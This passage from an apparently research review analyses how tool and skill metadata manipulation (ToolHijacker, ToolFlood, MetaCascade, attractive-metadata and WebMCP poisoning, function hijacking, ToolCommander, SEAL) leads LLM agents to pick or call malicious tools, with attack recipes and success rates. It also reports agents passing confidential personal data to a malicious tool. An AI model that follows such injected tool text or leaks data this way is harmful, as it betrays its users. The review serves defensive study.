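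Other experiments found that names matter less than descriptions. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) used ten groups of five interchangeable tools and replaced parts of their metadata with random text. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their inputs moved an average of 45% of choices from one tool to another. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved 42%. Changes to names alone had smaller and more erratic effects, and GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern.

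Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, give the most careful comparison, on newer models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They offered each model two, three or five tools that differed in only one part of their metadata, and rotated the order. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the order, they fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability of picking the tool in position i is

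P(i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j).

Here x_i is 1 if that tool has the first version of the text and 0 if it has the second. β measures the effect of the text, and γ_i measures the effect of the position. Ignoring position, if two tools differ only in this text, the odds of the model picking the one with the first version are e^β to 1.

The results with three tools covered up to 30 combinations of model and task. (In a few, the model's choices were too one-sided to give a finite estimate.)

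- Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates.
- Descriptions that also explained the inputs or results had a clear effect in 21 of 30, always in their favour. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the task of creating an issue in a code repository, β was 1.72, or odds of between 5 and 6 to 1.
- Input schemas had a clear effect in 23 of 28, with a median β of 3.82, or odds of about 46 to 1.

Models seem to use a tool's schema to decide when to call the tool as well as how, which is surprising because a schema is meant to describe only how. In two-tool tests on sending email, renaming the input "to" as "recipient_id" cut a tool's share to between 1% and 10%, while "receiver" left it at 35% to 51%. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, which the user hadn't given. When the user asked to copy a second person on the email and only one tool had an input for that,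 all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

Findings on names differ partly because the experiments tested different things. Li and colleagues compared common names with rarer but equally ordinary ones, while the other experiment tested a number that looks like a ranking. Neither tested names that praise the tool, which an attacker could use.

Position matters most when the text gives the model little reason to prefer one tool. In Li and colleagues' two-tool tests on placing an order, all five models picked the first tool in 92% to 100% of trials when only the names differed. When the schemas differed instead, GPT-5.4 mini picked the tool with separate inputs in 97% of trials and the first tool in only 51%. Blankenstein and colleagues found the same pattern in older models, which relied more on position when no tool clearly stood out. Always listing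 the edited tool first would therefore make an effect of position look like an effect of wording, which is why all these researchers rotated or shuffled their lists.

Blankenstein and colleagues also found that, across 50 real tools, promotional wording had little consistent relation to how often models chose a tool. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the request in meaning. This is compatible with Faghih and colleagues' finding that boasts are effective, because they added blunt claims of superiority to one of two otherwise identical tools, whereas ordinary listings may contain only mild promotion. The match in meaning also matters for applicability, because a seller can improve it for many kinds of request by listing more uses.

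### Are newer models harder to sway?

Many of the most striking results concern GPT-4.1, o4-mini and small open models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.1 seems unusually easy to influence. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave eight models 120 tasks and placed decoys among the real tools. One of the six kinds of decoy was a copy of a real tool with a description that exaggerated what it could do. When asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 skipped the plain unit converter and called an "advanced" one that claimed research-grade quality. It chose this kind of decoy in 57.9% of the tasks that included one.

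Across all six kinds, decoys made up an average of 31.1% of GPT-4.1's tool calls per task, the highest share among the six commercial models. The share was 17.8% for GPT-5.2, 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models did better overall, though not in a strict order, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 4.1%, did slightly better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 4.9%. Exaggerated power was also the decoy that most often fooled the commercial models, which largely ignored most of the others.

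Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning protects a model. Faghih and colleagues suggest that it may amplify some preferences, since o4-mini responded strongly to praise and famous names. Dai and colleagues suspect something similar of GPT-5. In 76.59% of tests on MetaTool, it picked an imitation whose description was the genuine tool's, wrapped in a tag that marked it as important. On their other benchmark, though, GPT-5 picked the tagged imitation in only 42.55% of tests, about as often as it would pick a plain copy.

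*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as buyers choosing among ten real data tools for Amazon or ten for Instagram. Five models, including these two, acted as sellers and rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds, instructed only to get selected more often. The new wording still influenced the buyers' choices. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, one buyer ended up choosing the most capable tool 90% of the time and the other 8%. But the buyers mostly switched to other tools that worked, and the share of questions they could answer fell by at most seven percentage points under four of the five seller models. It fell much further under the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

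### When every tool on the list can do the job

In all of these experiments except those with the decoys and the data tools, the favoured tool was always in scope, as it was in Saha and colleagues' test of rewritten skills. This limits what the experiments can show about applicability poisoning. Faghih and colleagues paired each tool with a working copy of itself. Sneh and colleagues chose five tools suited to each task, Dai and colleagues wrote imitations that offered the same function as the original, and Li and colleagues' tools could all serve the basic requests. A description could therefore get its tool chosen in 90% of such trials without causing a single false activation.

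The promotional edits make claims about a tool's quality, such as that it is the most effective weather tool, whereas an overbroad description makes claims about its scope, such as that a weather tool also handles travel planning. If quality claims make a model favour a tool, scope claims may well do so too, but an experimenter would have to test this with requests about travel.

Tang and colleagues come closer, because their tools differ in what they can do. They ran every tool on every product or account beforehand, so they knew which could answer each question. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, sellers claimed data that their tools didn't return and copied the wording of popular rivals. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate then fell from 88–89% to 29–31%, about what random choice would give. One of the ten tools, a database of seller contacts, could answer none of the questions.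 Buyers chose it only in rounds when its description presented it as a source of product data, so a false claim of scope caused this displacement. But every question called for a data tool, and buyers were instructed to choose one, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an inflated description makes an agent run a tool when it should run none.

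## How can a description win both the search and the final choice?

In most experiments on wording, the researchers put the edited tool on the model's list themselves. In a large library, a search must first retrieve the tool before the model can choose it, so an attacker needs a description that succeeds at both steps.

### Why breadth pays in a search

To see how a broad description affects retrieval, suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, the first for weather and the second for travel. A weather tool has the vector (1, 0) and a travel tool has (0, 1). A third tool, whose description claims to cover both subjects, has (0.71, 0.71). The table gives the cosine similarity between each tool and three possible requests.

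| Request | Weather tool | Travel tool | Broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only about weather, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Only about travel, (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| About both equally, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The broad tool ranks second for any request purely about weather or purely about travel, so it makes every shortlist of two but no shortlist of one. If half of these requests are about weather and half about travel, it appears on twice as many shortlists of two as either specialist. It does even better on mixed requests, where it can rank first.

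The advantage shrinks as a description covers more subjects. A tool that covers n unrelated subjects equally has a cosine of 1/√n with a request about any one of them, which is 0.5 for four subjects and 0.1 for a hundred. Even 0.1 is enough for second place if the library has one specialist per subject and every other tool scores lower. But five weather tools that each score 0.9 would fill a shortlist of five and exclude the broad tool. A minimum score of 0.6 would also exclude any tool that covers three or more subjects equally. Breadth therefore helps most when the shortlist is long, there is no minimum score and the library has few good specialists.

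Real embeddings are less regular than this example, and a crafted item can do better than the broad tool described here. Researchers who study image and audio search call an item that lies close to many queries a "hub". *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) distinguishes universal hubs, which come up for many irrelevant queries, from concept-specific hubs, which come up only for queries on a subject the attacker chose. According to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), earlier experiments on finding images from text produced a single hub that was the top result for 84% of test queries. The attackers used only 100 queries to make it, but it affected more than 21,000.

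In the example, the broad tool never comes first for a pure request because the specialists match their requests perfectly. Real matches are looser, which leaves room for a crafted item to get closer. The 84% is still a poor guide to what a tool's author could achieve, because an attacker can adjust an image in tiny steps until its embedding is in the right place, whereas a description has to be made of words, preferably coherent text.

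### Filling the shortlist with many tools

An attacker who can publish many tools can use them together instead of relying on one that covers everything. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) studies an attack that tries to fill every place on the shortlist so that the agent never sees a legitimate tool.

They say that a description covers a query if the cosine distance between them, which is 1 minus the cosine, is no more than some limit δ. In the invented library, the broad tool is at a distance of 0.29 from each pure request, so it covers both if δ is 0.3. Let N(q) be the number of the attacker's descriptions that cover query q, and let k be the length of the shortlist. With a fixed budget of tools, the attacker tries to maximise

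Σ min{k, N(q)},

where the sum runs over all the queries that the attacker wants to control. The cap at k stops the attacker from wasting tools. Once k of them cover a query, another adds nothing there and is better spent elsewhere.

The attacker gives a language model small random samples of the target queries and has it write tool descriptions that are relevant to every query in a sample. In embedding space, these descriptions tend to lie between the queries, much as the broad tool lies between weather and travel. The attacker then selects descriptions one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most coverage of the target queries. The attacker needs example queries and a substitute embedding model, but no access to the real search engine or the legitimate tools.

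Coverage alone doesn't guarantee control of the search results, because an honest tool that is closer to the query keeps its rank. In the invented library, the weather tool would still come first for a weather request, however many copies of the broad tool were added. But on ToolBench, a large collection of real tool descriptions, Jawad and Brunel report success rates of up to 95% after adding tools equal to about 1% of the collection. In a catalogue of 10,000 tools, that would be 100 new ones. The attack therefore depends on a catalogue that lets one party publish many tools, so the researchers exclude vetted company catalogues.

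### One description in two parts

Publishing a single tool takes less effort and attracts less attention than publishing many. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack that uses only one malicious tool. The attacker picks one task, such as finding pictures of space, and wants the agent to choose the malicious tool for that task however the user phrases the request. The attacker can't see the users' requests, the other tools, the search engine or the model, and can't test the attack on the real system.

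Instead, the attacker practises on a stand-in. A language model invents m practice requests q₁, …, q_m for the task and a small practice library D. The attacker also sets up a substitute search engine, which returns the k best tools for a request, and a substitute model E, which picks one of them. The aim is to find a description d that maximises

(1/m) Σ 1[E(q_i, Top-k(q_i; D ∪ {d})) = d].

The bracket equals 1 if the stand-in model picks the malicious tool from the search results for request q_i, and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is therefore the share of practice requests on which the attack succeeds at both steps. The main experiments used only five practice requests per task, each with four other tools.

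This quantity is hard to maximise directly, because it jumps between a few values and gives little hint of which words to change. Shi and colleagues therefore split the description into two parts and write them one after the other:

- The first part, R, is for the search. A language model reads the practice requests and writes a general account of a tool that could handle them. Because this account has much the same meaning as the requests, its embedding is close to theirs.
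- The second part, S, is for the final choice. A language model writes several versions of a persuasive passage, the stand-in model chooses among five tools, and the most successful versions go through to the next round. The process stops when one version wins on every practice request or the rounds run out.

The attacker then joins R and S into one description. Another version of the attack changes individual tokens using gradients, which are calculations of how each change would affect the stand-in system's output. This version needs access to the stand-ins' internals, but not the real system's.

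Shi and colleagues tested ten tasks on MetaTool, which has 199 benign tools, and ten on ToolBench, which has 9,650. They phrased each task 100 ways, and the search shortlisted five tools for each request. With the gradient-free method, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96.7% of requests on MetaTool and 88.2% on ToolBench. Across the eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the rate ranged from 85.4% to 99.6% on MetaTool and from 77.7% to 93.6% on ToolBench. The malicious tool made the shortlist for 99.9% of requests on MetaTool and 96.1% on ToolBench, so the search explains less than half of the drop in GPT-4o's rate between the two.

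The researchers also tested the two parts separately, using GPT-4o and one task from MetaTool.

| Text in the description | Search returned the tool | GPT-4o chose the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Only R, written for the search | 100% | 5% |
| Only S, written for the choice | 65% | 63% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |

With R alone, the tool always reached the shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it less often than a random pick from five tools would have. With S alone, GPT-4o chose the tool almost every time it was shortlisted, but it missed the shortlist for about a third of requests. When the two were joined, R still got the tool shortlisted and S still got it chosen, with no visible loss in either.

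A description that merely ordered the model to name the malicious tool succeeded for only 6.0% of requests on MetaTool and 24.8% on ToolBench. Shi and colleagues attribute these low rates to the search, since an order with no information about the task matches a request poorly. Simple requests to use a tool worked much better in Faghih and colleagues' tests because the edited tool was already on the list and kept its original description.

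ToolHijacker doesn't show whether claims alone would be enough for the second part, because the researchers told the writing model to use both firm directions and misleading suggestions that the tool was the best available. The attack therefore overlaps with hidden-instruction poisoning, even though its goal is to win selection.

### A precise aim rather than a broad one

When Shi and colleagues cut the shortlist to one tool, the search still returned the malicious tool for 89% of requests, so it must have outranked every honest tool on those requests. The broad tool in the invented library could never do that on a pure request. The malicious tool could because R describes only one task, which puts its embedding close to those of requests for that task, much like the weather tool at (1, 0).

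A further test confirms that the attack is narrow. The researchers tested a malicious tool written for one task on 600 requests from six other tasks. With the gradient-free method, the search never returned the tool. With the gradient method, the search returned it for 1.83% of requests, but the model never chose it. A successful ToolHijacker attack can therefore divert requests for its target task from suitable tools without making the malicious tool look relevant to other tasks.

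A registry that checked only for broad descriptions could therefore miss this attack. By contrast, a description that claims twenty subjects may get onto many shortlists, but it will usually rank below specialized descriptions and succeed only if the model still picks it over them.

### Search and choice on ClawHub

ToolHijacker used invented malicious tools, while Saha and colleagues started with 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. Saha and colleagues tested the search and the final choice in separate experiments.

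For the search, the researchers added 20 tokens to the end of each SKILL.md file, which lengthened it by about 1% on average. They used a small language model to generate possible next tokens and measured how close each modified file's embedding came to a category query such as "travel". They kept the four closest versions and repeated the process until they had 20 tokens. The additions often read like lists of loosely related words. Because they are outside the description, this method works only if the registry's search engine reads the whole file.

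With an OpenAI embedding model, the modified file scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. When ranked against the 20 skills in its category, it came in the top ten 80% of the time, the top five 65% and the top three 56%. A skill placed at random would reach the top ten about half the time and the top three about 15% of the time, so the top-three result is further above chance.

Beating the original is a weak test, because even a tiny increase in the score counts as a win. When the researchers used the same method on two other embedding models and then tested the modified files on OpenAI's, the files still beat their originals in about 80% of cases. But their scores rose by only about 1%, compared with 16% when the attack used OpenAI's model directly. They reached the top ten in about 50% of cases, roughly what chance would give. Additions made with gradients transferred somewhat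 better, reaching the top ten about 60% of the time. An attacker therefore benefits a lot from querying the registry's own search engine.

Registries may also take popularity into account. Saha and colleagues modelled ClawHub's ranking as

score = keyword match + embedding match + 0.08 · log(1 + downloads).

The modified skills won in 74% of cases when given 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills. In a harder test, the attacker's skill had no downloads and competed with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. It won in 94% of cases when those skills first appeared but in only 40% an hour later.

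The formula may explain why an hour could matter so much, because the logarithm rises fastest at the start. If it is a natural logarithm, a skill's first ten downloads add 0.19 to its score, while the next 569 add only 0.32 more. Honest skills that get a few early downloads therefore gain a lead that 20 extra tokens often can't overcome.

In the experiment on the final choice, agents picked the altered skill in 77.6% of trials. The researchers made four variants of each skill by adding one sentence to its description. The sentence claimed that the skill was the best, told the agent to choose it, said that it was actively maintained, or vouched for its security. Five suitable requests per skill gave 2,000 paired trials for each of four models. The sentences that called the skill the best or told the agent to choose it had the largest effects. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B chose the altered skill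 in more than 80% of trials.

Saha and colleagues say the two skills in each pair differ only in the added sentence, but in their printed examples the altered skill's name also ends in "-pro". If this was true of all the pairs, the name may account for some of the preference reflected in the 77.6% figure.

Only an experiment that runs both steps on the same skill can give the combined success rate. In separate tests, 65% of modified skills reached the top five and agents preferred 77.6% of altered descriptions. Multiplying these gives about 50%, but the 77.6% comes from a choice between two skills, whereas a shortlist of five has three more competitors. The extra sentence would also slightly change the file's embedding, and with it the skill's place in the search results.

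### The same skill through both steps

In an experiment reported in *MetaCascade*, Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the search put the malicious skill in the top five and the agent then chose it.

The first attempt combined Saha and colleagues' two attacks. The search returned the altered skills in the top five for 90% of tasks, but the agents chose them for only about 37%. So when an altered skill was on the list, the agents picked it about 41% of the time. That is about twice the 20% expected from a random pick, but far below 77.6%.

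Wen and colleagues' own attack copies an existing skill and replaces only its name and description. It works as follows:

- A language model reads the whole skill and records what it can do, including its inputs, outputs and limits.
- The model writes eight versions of the skill that present the same abilities from different angles. A checking step rejects any version that adds or drops a function.
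- Four of the versions supply material for the new metadata, and the other four serve as rivals.
- A model chooses between the new metadata and the rivals on four practice tasks, three times per task and in shuffled order. After each loss, a model suggests what the metadata lacked, such as a mention of the output that the task required.
- The writing model uses these suggestions to revise the best metadata so far. It stops after three rounds, or earlier if the metadata wins at least 80% of the practice trials.

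The researchers tested the attack on four collections with 102,368 skills in total. They altered 1,540 of these and gave two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, 7,690 tasks that had not been used to develop the attack. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4. The malicious skill won both the search and the final choice in 74.24% of tasks on average, ranging from 66.87% to 78.33% across the eight combinations of agent and collection. Four defences lowered the average but did not stop the attack.

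Almost all of the improvement over the joined version of Saha and colleagues' attacks came at the final choice. The search returned the malicious skill in the top five for 93% of tasks, only slightly more than before, but the agents now chose it about 80% of the time when it was on the list. It ranked first for only 50% of tasks, so the agents passed over a higher-ranked skill to choose it for at least 24% of tasks, even though they could see each skill's rank and similarity score.

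When Wen and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that the eight versions, which described the skill from several angles, mainly helped in the search, while the practice contests mainly helped with the agent's choice. ToolHijacker's parts divided in a similar way. Without the contests, the malicious skill still ranked first for 49% of tasks, but the success rate fell to 50%. Without the eight versions, it ranked first for only 36% of tasks, but the success rate was 60%.

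The attack didn't depend much on the particular models. When the agents ran on four other language models, success rates ranged from 60% to 86%. Changing the embedding model shifted the rate at which the skill ranked first by up to 22 percentage points, but it shifted the success rate by less than 7. Writing the metadata took about 33 calls per skill to a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

### Accurate text can win too

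All of MetaCascade's tasks are within the original skill's scope. A language model wrote them from the skill's files, and a review step rejected any task for which the skill wasn't the main way to do the work. The new metadata also isn't allowed to claim abilities the skill lacks. If these checks worked, an accurate applicability condition would return 1 for every task, so none of the successful attacks involved a false activation.

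A registry therefore couldn't stop this attack just by removing false claims. The danger comes from who controls the skill and what its instructions or code do after activation, which Wen and colleagues did not test.

Because the tasks came from the skill's own files, even an unaltered copy should win fairly often. The main comparison includes only attacks, so it doesn't show how often. Two of these attacks, DDIPE and SkillJect, aim to cause harm after activation rather than to win selection. They succeeded for 27% and 28% of tasks, which gives a rough idea of how often a skill succeeds without text designed to get it chosen. MetaCascade's success rate was more than 45 percentage points higher.

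### What each study counts as success

The headline figures from these studies measure different things, although they look similar. The last column of the table gives a rough comparison for each.

| Result | What counts as success | Competitors | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker, 96.7% | The search returns the tool and GPT-4o chooses it | 199 tools, with five places on the shortlist | 20% for a random pick from the shortlist |
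| ClawHub search, 86% | The modified file scores higher than the original | The original | 50% if changes to the score were random |
| ClawHub search, 80% | The modified file ranks in the top ten | 20 skills in the same category | About 50% for a random rank |
| ClawHub choice, 77.6% | The agent chooses the altered skill | The original | 50% for a random pick |
| MetaCascade, 74.24% | The search returns the skill and the agent chooses it | 17,810 to 29,543 skills, with five places on the shortlist | 27% to 28% for attacks not aimed at selection |

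MetaCascade has the lowest figure but arguably the hardest test, since a skill had to beat the others in a large library on new tasks without making false claims. ToolHijacker also had to win both the search and the final choice, but it faced older models and could use commands. Its ToolBench test, where it competed with 9,650 tools, is therefore closer to MetaCascade's than the test that produced its better-known 96.7% figure.

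None of these successes required a capability to run outside its scope. A capability with an overbroad description would also have to win on requests it can't properly serve.

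## Does manipulated metadata make a capability run where it does not belong?

Manipulated metadata sometimes makes agents run a capability where it doesn't belong. When an attacker presented an unneeded tool as a routine step in a task, three models from 2025 and 2026 called it in 38% to 78% of runs, although they never called an extra tool with a neutral name and description. Other wording was far less effective, and advertising language that leads agents to choose one equivalent tool over another had almost no effect when the advertised tool didn't suit the request. Researchers don't seem to have run the most direct test yet, which would change only a capability's claimed scope and count how often agents activate it outside its purpose when they are free to decline.

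### Experiments that force a choice

An experiment can reveal false activations only if it includes requests outside the capability's purpose, and it can measure them properly only if the agent is also allowed to use no capability at all. Many selection experiments meet neither condition. In ToolHijacker's main tests, every request matched the task that the malicious tool advertised, and Shi and colleagues instructed the model to "choose exactly one tool" and to output only its name.

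Forcing an agent to choose a tool is a reasonable way to measure its preference among suitable tools, but it makes a false activation rate meaningless. Suppose a request suits none of five listed tools. An agent that must choose one will make a false activation every time, regardless of their descriptions, so the tools' rates average 20%. If an edited description raises one tool's rate from 20% to 80%, the other four lose 60 percentage points between them and the total stays at 100%. If the agent could decline, the same edit might raise the tool's rate from 0% to 80% or only from 0% to 1%, and the forced choice can't distinguish these cases.

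Attackers often have reasons to keep a malicious capability within its scope, which also shapes the experiments. *Surviving the Router* (2026) optimises the name, description and instructions of a malicious skill so that a search returns it and the agent runs a hidden payload. The attack is also meant to leave the agent able to finish the user's task, because a skill that fails at its advertised job is unlikely to stay in use. Shi and colleagues' side test on out-of-scope requests does not settle the question, because they had written the malicious tool's description for a single task.

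### A tool written to attract any request

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, aimed for breadth. Their stated goal is a malicious tool that the agent prefers whatever the user asks. The attacker can't see the agent's instructions or internals, and works as follows:

- The attacker collects sample requests and ordinary tools from public datasets.
- A language model writes a batch of new tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs.
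- The attacker measures p, the share of sample requests on which a test agent picks each new tool.
- Each tool gets the score p + λ(p − p₀), where p₀ is the share for the earlier tool that it grew out of and λ sets how much improvement counts. The best-scoring tools become the starting point for the next batch.

The researchers tested the attack on agents in ten simulated jobs, including IT operations and portfolio management. The attacker knew the agent's field and available tools in the targeted version, and neither in the untargeted version. The table shows how often each model called the malicious tool, as a percentage. The third column of figures is for metadata that a language model wrote on request, without the rounds of improvement.

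| Model | Targeted | Untargeted | Untargeted, no refinement | Untargeted, through MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 83.1 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 76.6 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5 | 39.0 | 25.6 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 23.1 | 6.8 | 20.3 |

The paper's headline range of 81% to 95% covers only targeted attacks, in which the attacker could tailor the metadata to the task. The untargeted figures are more relevant to overbreadth, and they vary far more between models. Two of the four models called a generic tool most of the time, while the other two usually didn't. The phrases that Mo and colleagues found especially attractive to agents include "comprehensive" and "insight across domains", which are claims about a tool's scope as much as its quality.

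The malicious tool was designed to collect private data, and each job came with its own tools for the work, so the user gained nothing from the calls. When the agents called the malicious tool, they nearly always filled in personal details that their instructions had marked as confidential.

It is less clear whether the agents were free to use no tool. In the paper's formal model, the agent must pick the highest-scoring tool and cannot pick none. The task completion scores are also puzzling. Adding explicit commands to the untargeted attack on GPT-4o-mini raised the share of runs that called the malicious tool from 23.1% to 97.2%, and raised task completion from 46.3% to 97.3%. With Llama and Qwen running through MCP, the completion rate and the attack success rate were identical to two decimal places. This could happen if the scoring counted a call to the malicious tool as part of completing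 the task. If so, the scores are poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that the attack barely disturbs the user's work.

The main results also don't include a run in which the same malicious tool has a plain description, so readers can't calculate how many of the calls the attractive wording caused.

### An unnecessary step on a web page

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral baseline. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visitor's agent. The attacker controls third-party code on the page, such as an advertising script, and uses it to add a tool to the site's list.

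The researchers gave agents four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, checking out of an online shop with a coupon, and updating a graphics driver. Each task required three legitimate tools in a fixed order. The agent could finish without the attacker's tool, so every call to it was unnecessary. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent called the attacker's tool.

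| How the attacker presented the unneeded tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral name and description | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An order to call it before a legitimate step | 78 | 38 | 62 |
| An order inside a description of 1,203 words | 35 | 0 | 72 |
| A businesslike name and a warning about skipping the step | 55 | 50 | 12 |
| A statement that a later tool depends on it | 8 | 30 | 0 |
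| A label saying that policy requires it | 18 | 0 | 32 |
| A note marking it as read-only | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The zeros in the first row show that the agents didn't call unfamiliar tools merely because they were available. The wording made the difference.

The most effective text was an order, so this result overlaps with hidden-instruction poisoning. The businesslike name and warning contained no order but still produced false activations in 39% of runs on average. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the name alone, but the description in their example also suggests that reports may display badly if the agent skips the formatting step. Either way, the attacker made a false claim about when the tool was needed, and two of the three models acted on it about half the time. The agents could do little to check such claims, since a website might really require its visitors' reports to go through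 a formatter.

These percentages come from small samples. Lee and colleagues mention 40 runs for one model in one condition. If every model had 40 runs in each condition, the 38% for Claude is 15 of 40 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 53%. A result of 0 in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

The attack was hard to notice because agents completed the user's task in 81% of runs with either the order or the neutral tool. The order succeeded in 82% of runs if the tool appeared before the agent had handled any sensitive information, but in 28% if it appeared just before the last step. Newer models weren't always more resistant. GPT-5.4 followed the order slightly more often than GPT-4o (78% against 72%), while Claude Opus 4.6 followed it about half as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38% against 75%).

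The results of a follow-up test on single parts of the metadata deserve less weight. With the read-only note alone, the three models called the tool in 60%, 100% and 100% of runs, compared with at most 10% in the main tests. But the tool in the follow-up also had a name that suggested audit logging, while the neutral comparison tool had a different name, so the effect can't be attributed to the note alone. Every percentage in the follow-up is also a multiple of 20, which suggests very few runs.

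### Displacing a tool that fits

The added web tool ran alongside the legitimate ones. In *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026) instead studied displacement, in which the agent calls the wrong tool in place of the right one. They used 200 requests, each with two to four listed functions, or tools, only one of which was right. They picked one of the others as the target and tried to make the model call it. In one demonstration, the right tool was one that lists the channels in Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the attack targeted a tool that posts a message there.

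The attacker changes only the target's description, by inserting 60 tokens. An algorithm picks them by calculating how each possible change would affect the model's output, and it keeps changes that reduce

L = −log P(target's name | request and function list).

The loss L is small when the model is likely to begin its answer by calling the target. The tokens don't have to describe the tool or make sense to a reader to lower L. But the attacker needs access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models don't give out.

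The attack succeeded on 97% of requests with Llama 3.2 3B, 99% with Mistral 7B and between 70% and 100% with three Qwen3 models. Most of the resulting calls also had valid inputs, so they would have run. A description can therefore make a model call a tool that clearly doesn't fit the request, even when a suitable tool is on the same list.

Belkhiter and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that rewrites a description to make its tool sound preferable, and it had little or no effect on their own requests. In those requests, the promoted tool usually did something quite different from what the user wanted. The attack's success rate was between 0% and 10%, but even without an attack the models had failed to call the right function on up to 12% of requests. Belkhiter and colleagues had first confirmed that the attack worked in its original setting, where all the tools did the same job.

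This is the best available evidence against assuming that preference experiments predict overbreadth, but it comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters and lists with an obvious right answer. The promotional text also praised the tool without necessarily widening its claimed scope.

Another comparison suggests that false claims about a tool's scope might work better. The researchers had a larger model write a new function for each request and added it to the list. The models called it in 79% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. The researchers scored only which function the model named and whether the inputs were valid, so the result didn't depend on whether the function had working code. An attacker could write an equally fitting description for a tool that does something else. Tang and colleagues' buyers made this kind of mistake when they chose a contact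 database that was described as a source of product data.

Belkhiter and colleagues also looked for a single insertion that would work on many requests. When they trained it on requests for one function with varying details, it succeeded on 62.5% to 81.9% of unseen rewordings, but it failed on requests for other functions. When they included those requests in the training, one insertion could divert several kinds of request on Llama 3.2 3B at a comparable success rate, though it took longer to find. No list had more than four functions, so the insertion diverted requests for only two or three of them. Insertions made for one model succeeded on another in only 11% to 28% of cases, and the researchers didn't test commercial models.

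Every request in these experiments had a suitable function on the list, so declining was never the correct response. The results concern displacement and do not show how often a model would call an unsuitable function when no listed function fits.

### Unscheduled calls in ToolCommander

An attacker can also push an agent to call a tool without changing that tool's metadata. *From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool call as "unscheduled" if the attacker forces it although the user's request doesn't need it. In the paper's system, ToolCommander, the agent first calls a manipulator tool that the attacker has published. The text this tool returns then pushes the agent to call a second tool, the target.

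The experiment used requests about YouTube, email and stocks, and a library of more than 16,000 real tools. For each subject, the target was a tool that the search often returned but the agent called no more than 30% of the time. The attack reached 100% success for some combinations of model and subject, but nearly always on requests that the attacker already knew. The table shows the attack's success on new requests when the attacker could see the internals of a search engine built for this library.

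| Model | YouTube | Email | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 43% | 7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% | 5% |

These percentages count only cases in which the search returned the target and the agent called the manipulator, so they would be lower as a share of all requests. More importantly, agents called each target up to 30% of the time without an attack. Only three of the nine results exceed 30%, so the other six don't clearly show that the attack had any effect. Some of the calls may also have been useful to the user.

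The manipulator tool gives clearer evidence that a capability can run where it doesn't belong, because it did none of the user's work. On new email requests, the search returned it 46% of the time. When it was returned, GPT-4o mini called it essentially every time, but Qwen2 called it only about 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues optimised the description to match requests and also designed the tool to get called, so their results can't separate the effect of claims from that of commands.

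### Planting the conditions for activation

Like the environment route, ToolCommander's second step uses text that the agent encounters while working. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes the same vulnerability in skills. All installed skills read from and write to the same context, so one skill's output can influence which skill the agent invokes next.

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a tool that has a stated activation condition with planted content that meets it. In the main example, the attacker disguises a malicious tool as a utility for repairing garbled text, with a description that directs the agent to use it whenever retrieved text is corrupted. The attacker then plants a garbled fragment on a page the agent is likely to read. The user wants something unrelated, such as film recommendations.

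The success of the simplest version of this attack depended heavily on the model. Zhou and colleagues tested seven scenarios and placed the fragment at each possible point in turn, for 52 placements in all. Llama 3.1 8B called the tool immediately after 38 of them, while Qwen2.5 7B did so after only 4. In longer tasks, several models stopped responding to the fragment as the context grew.

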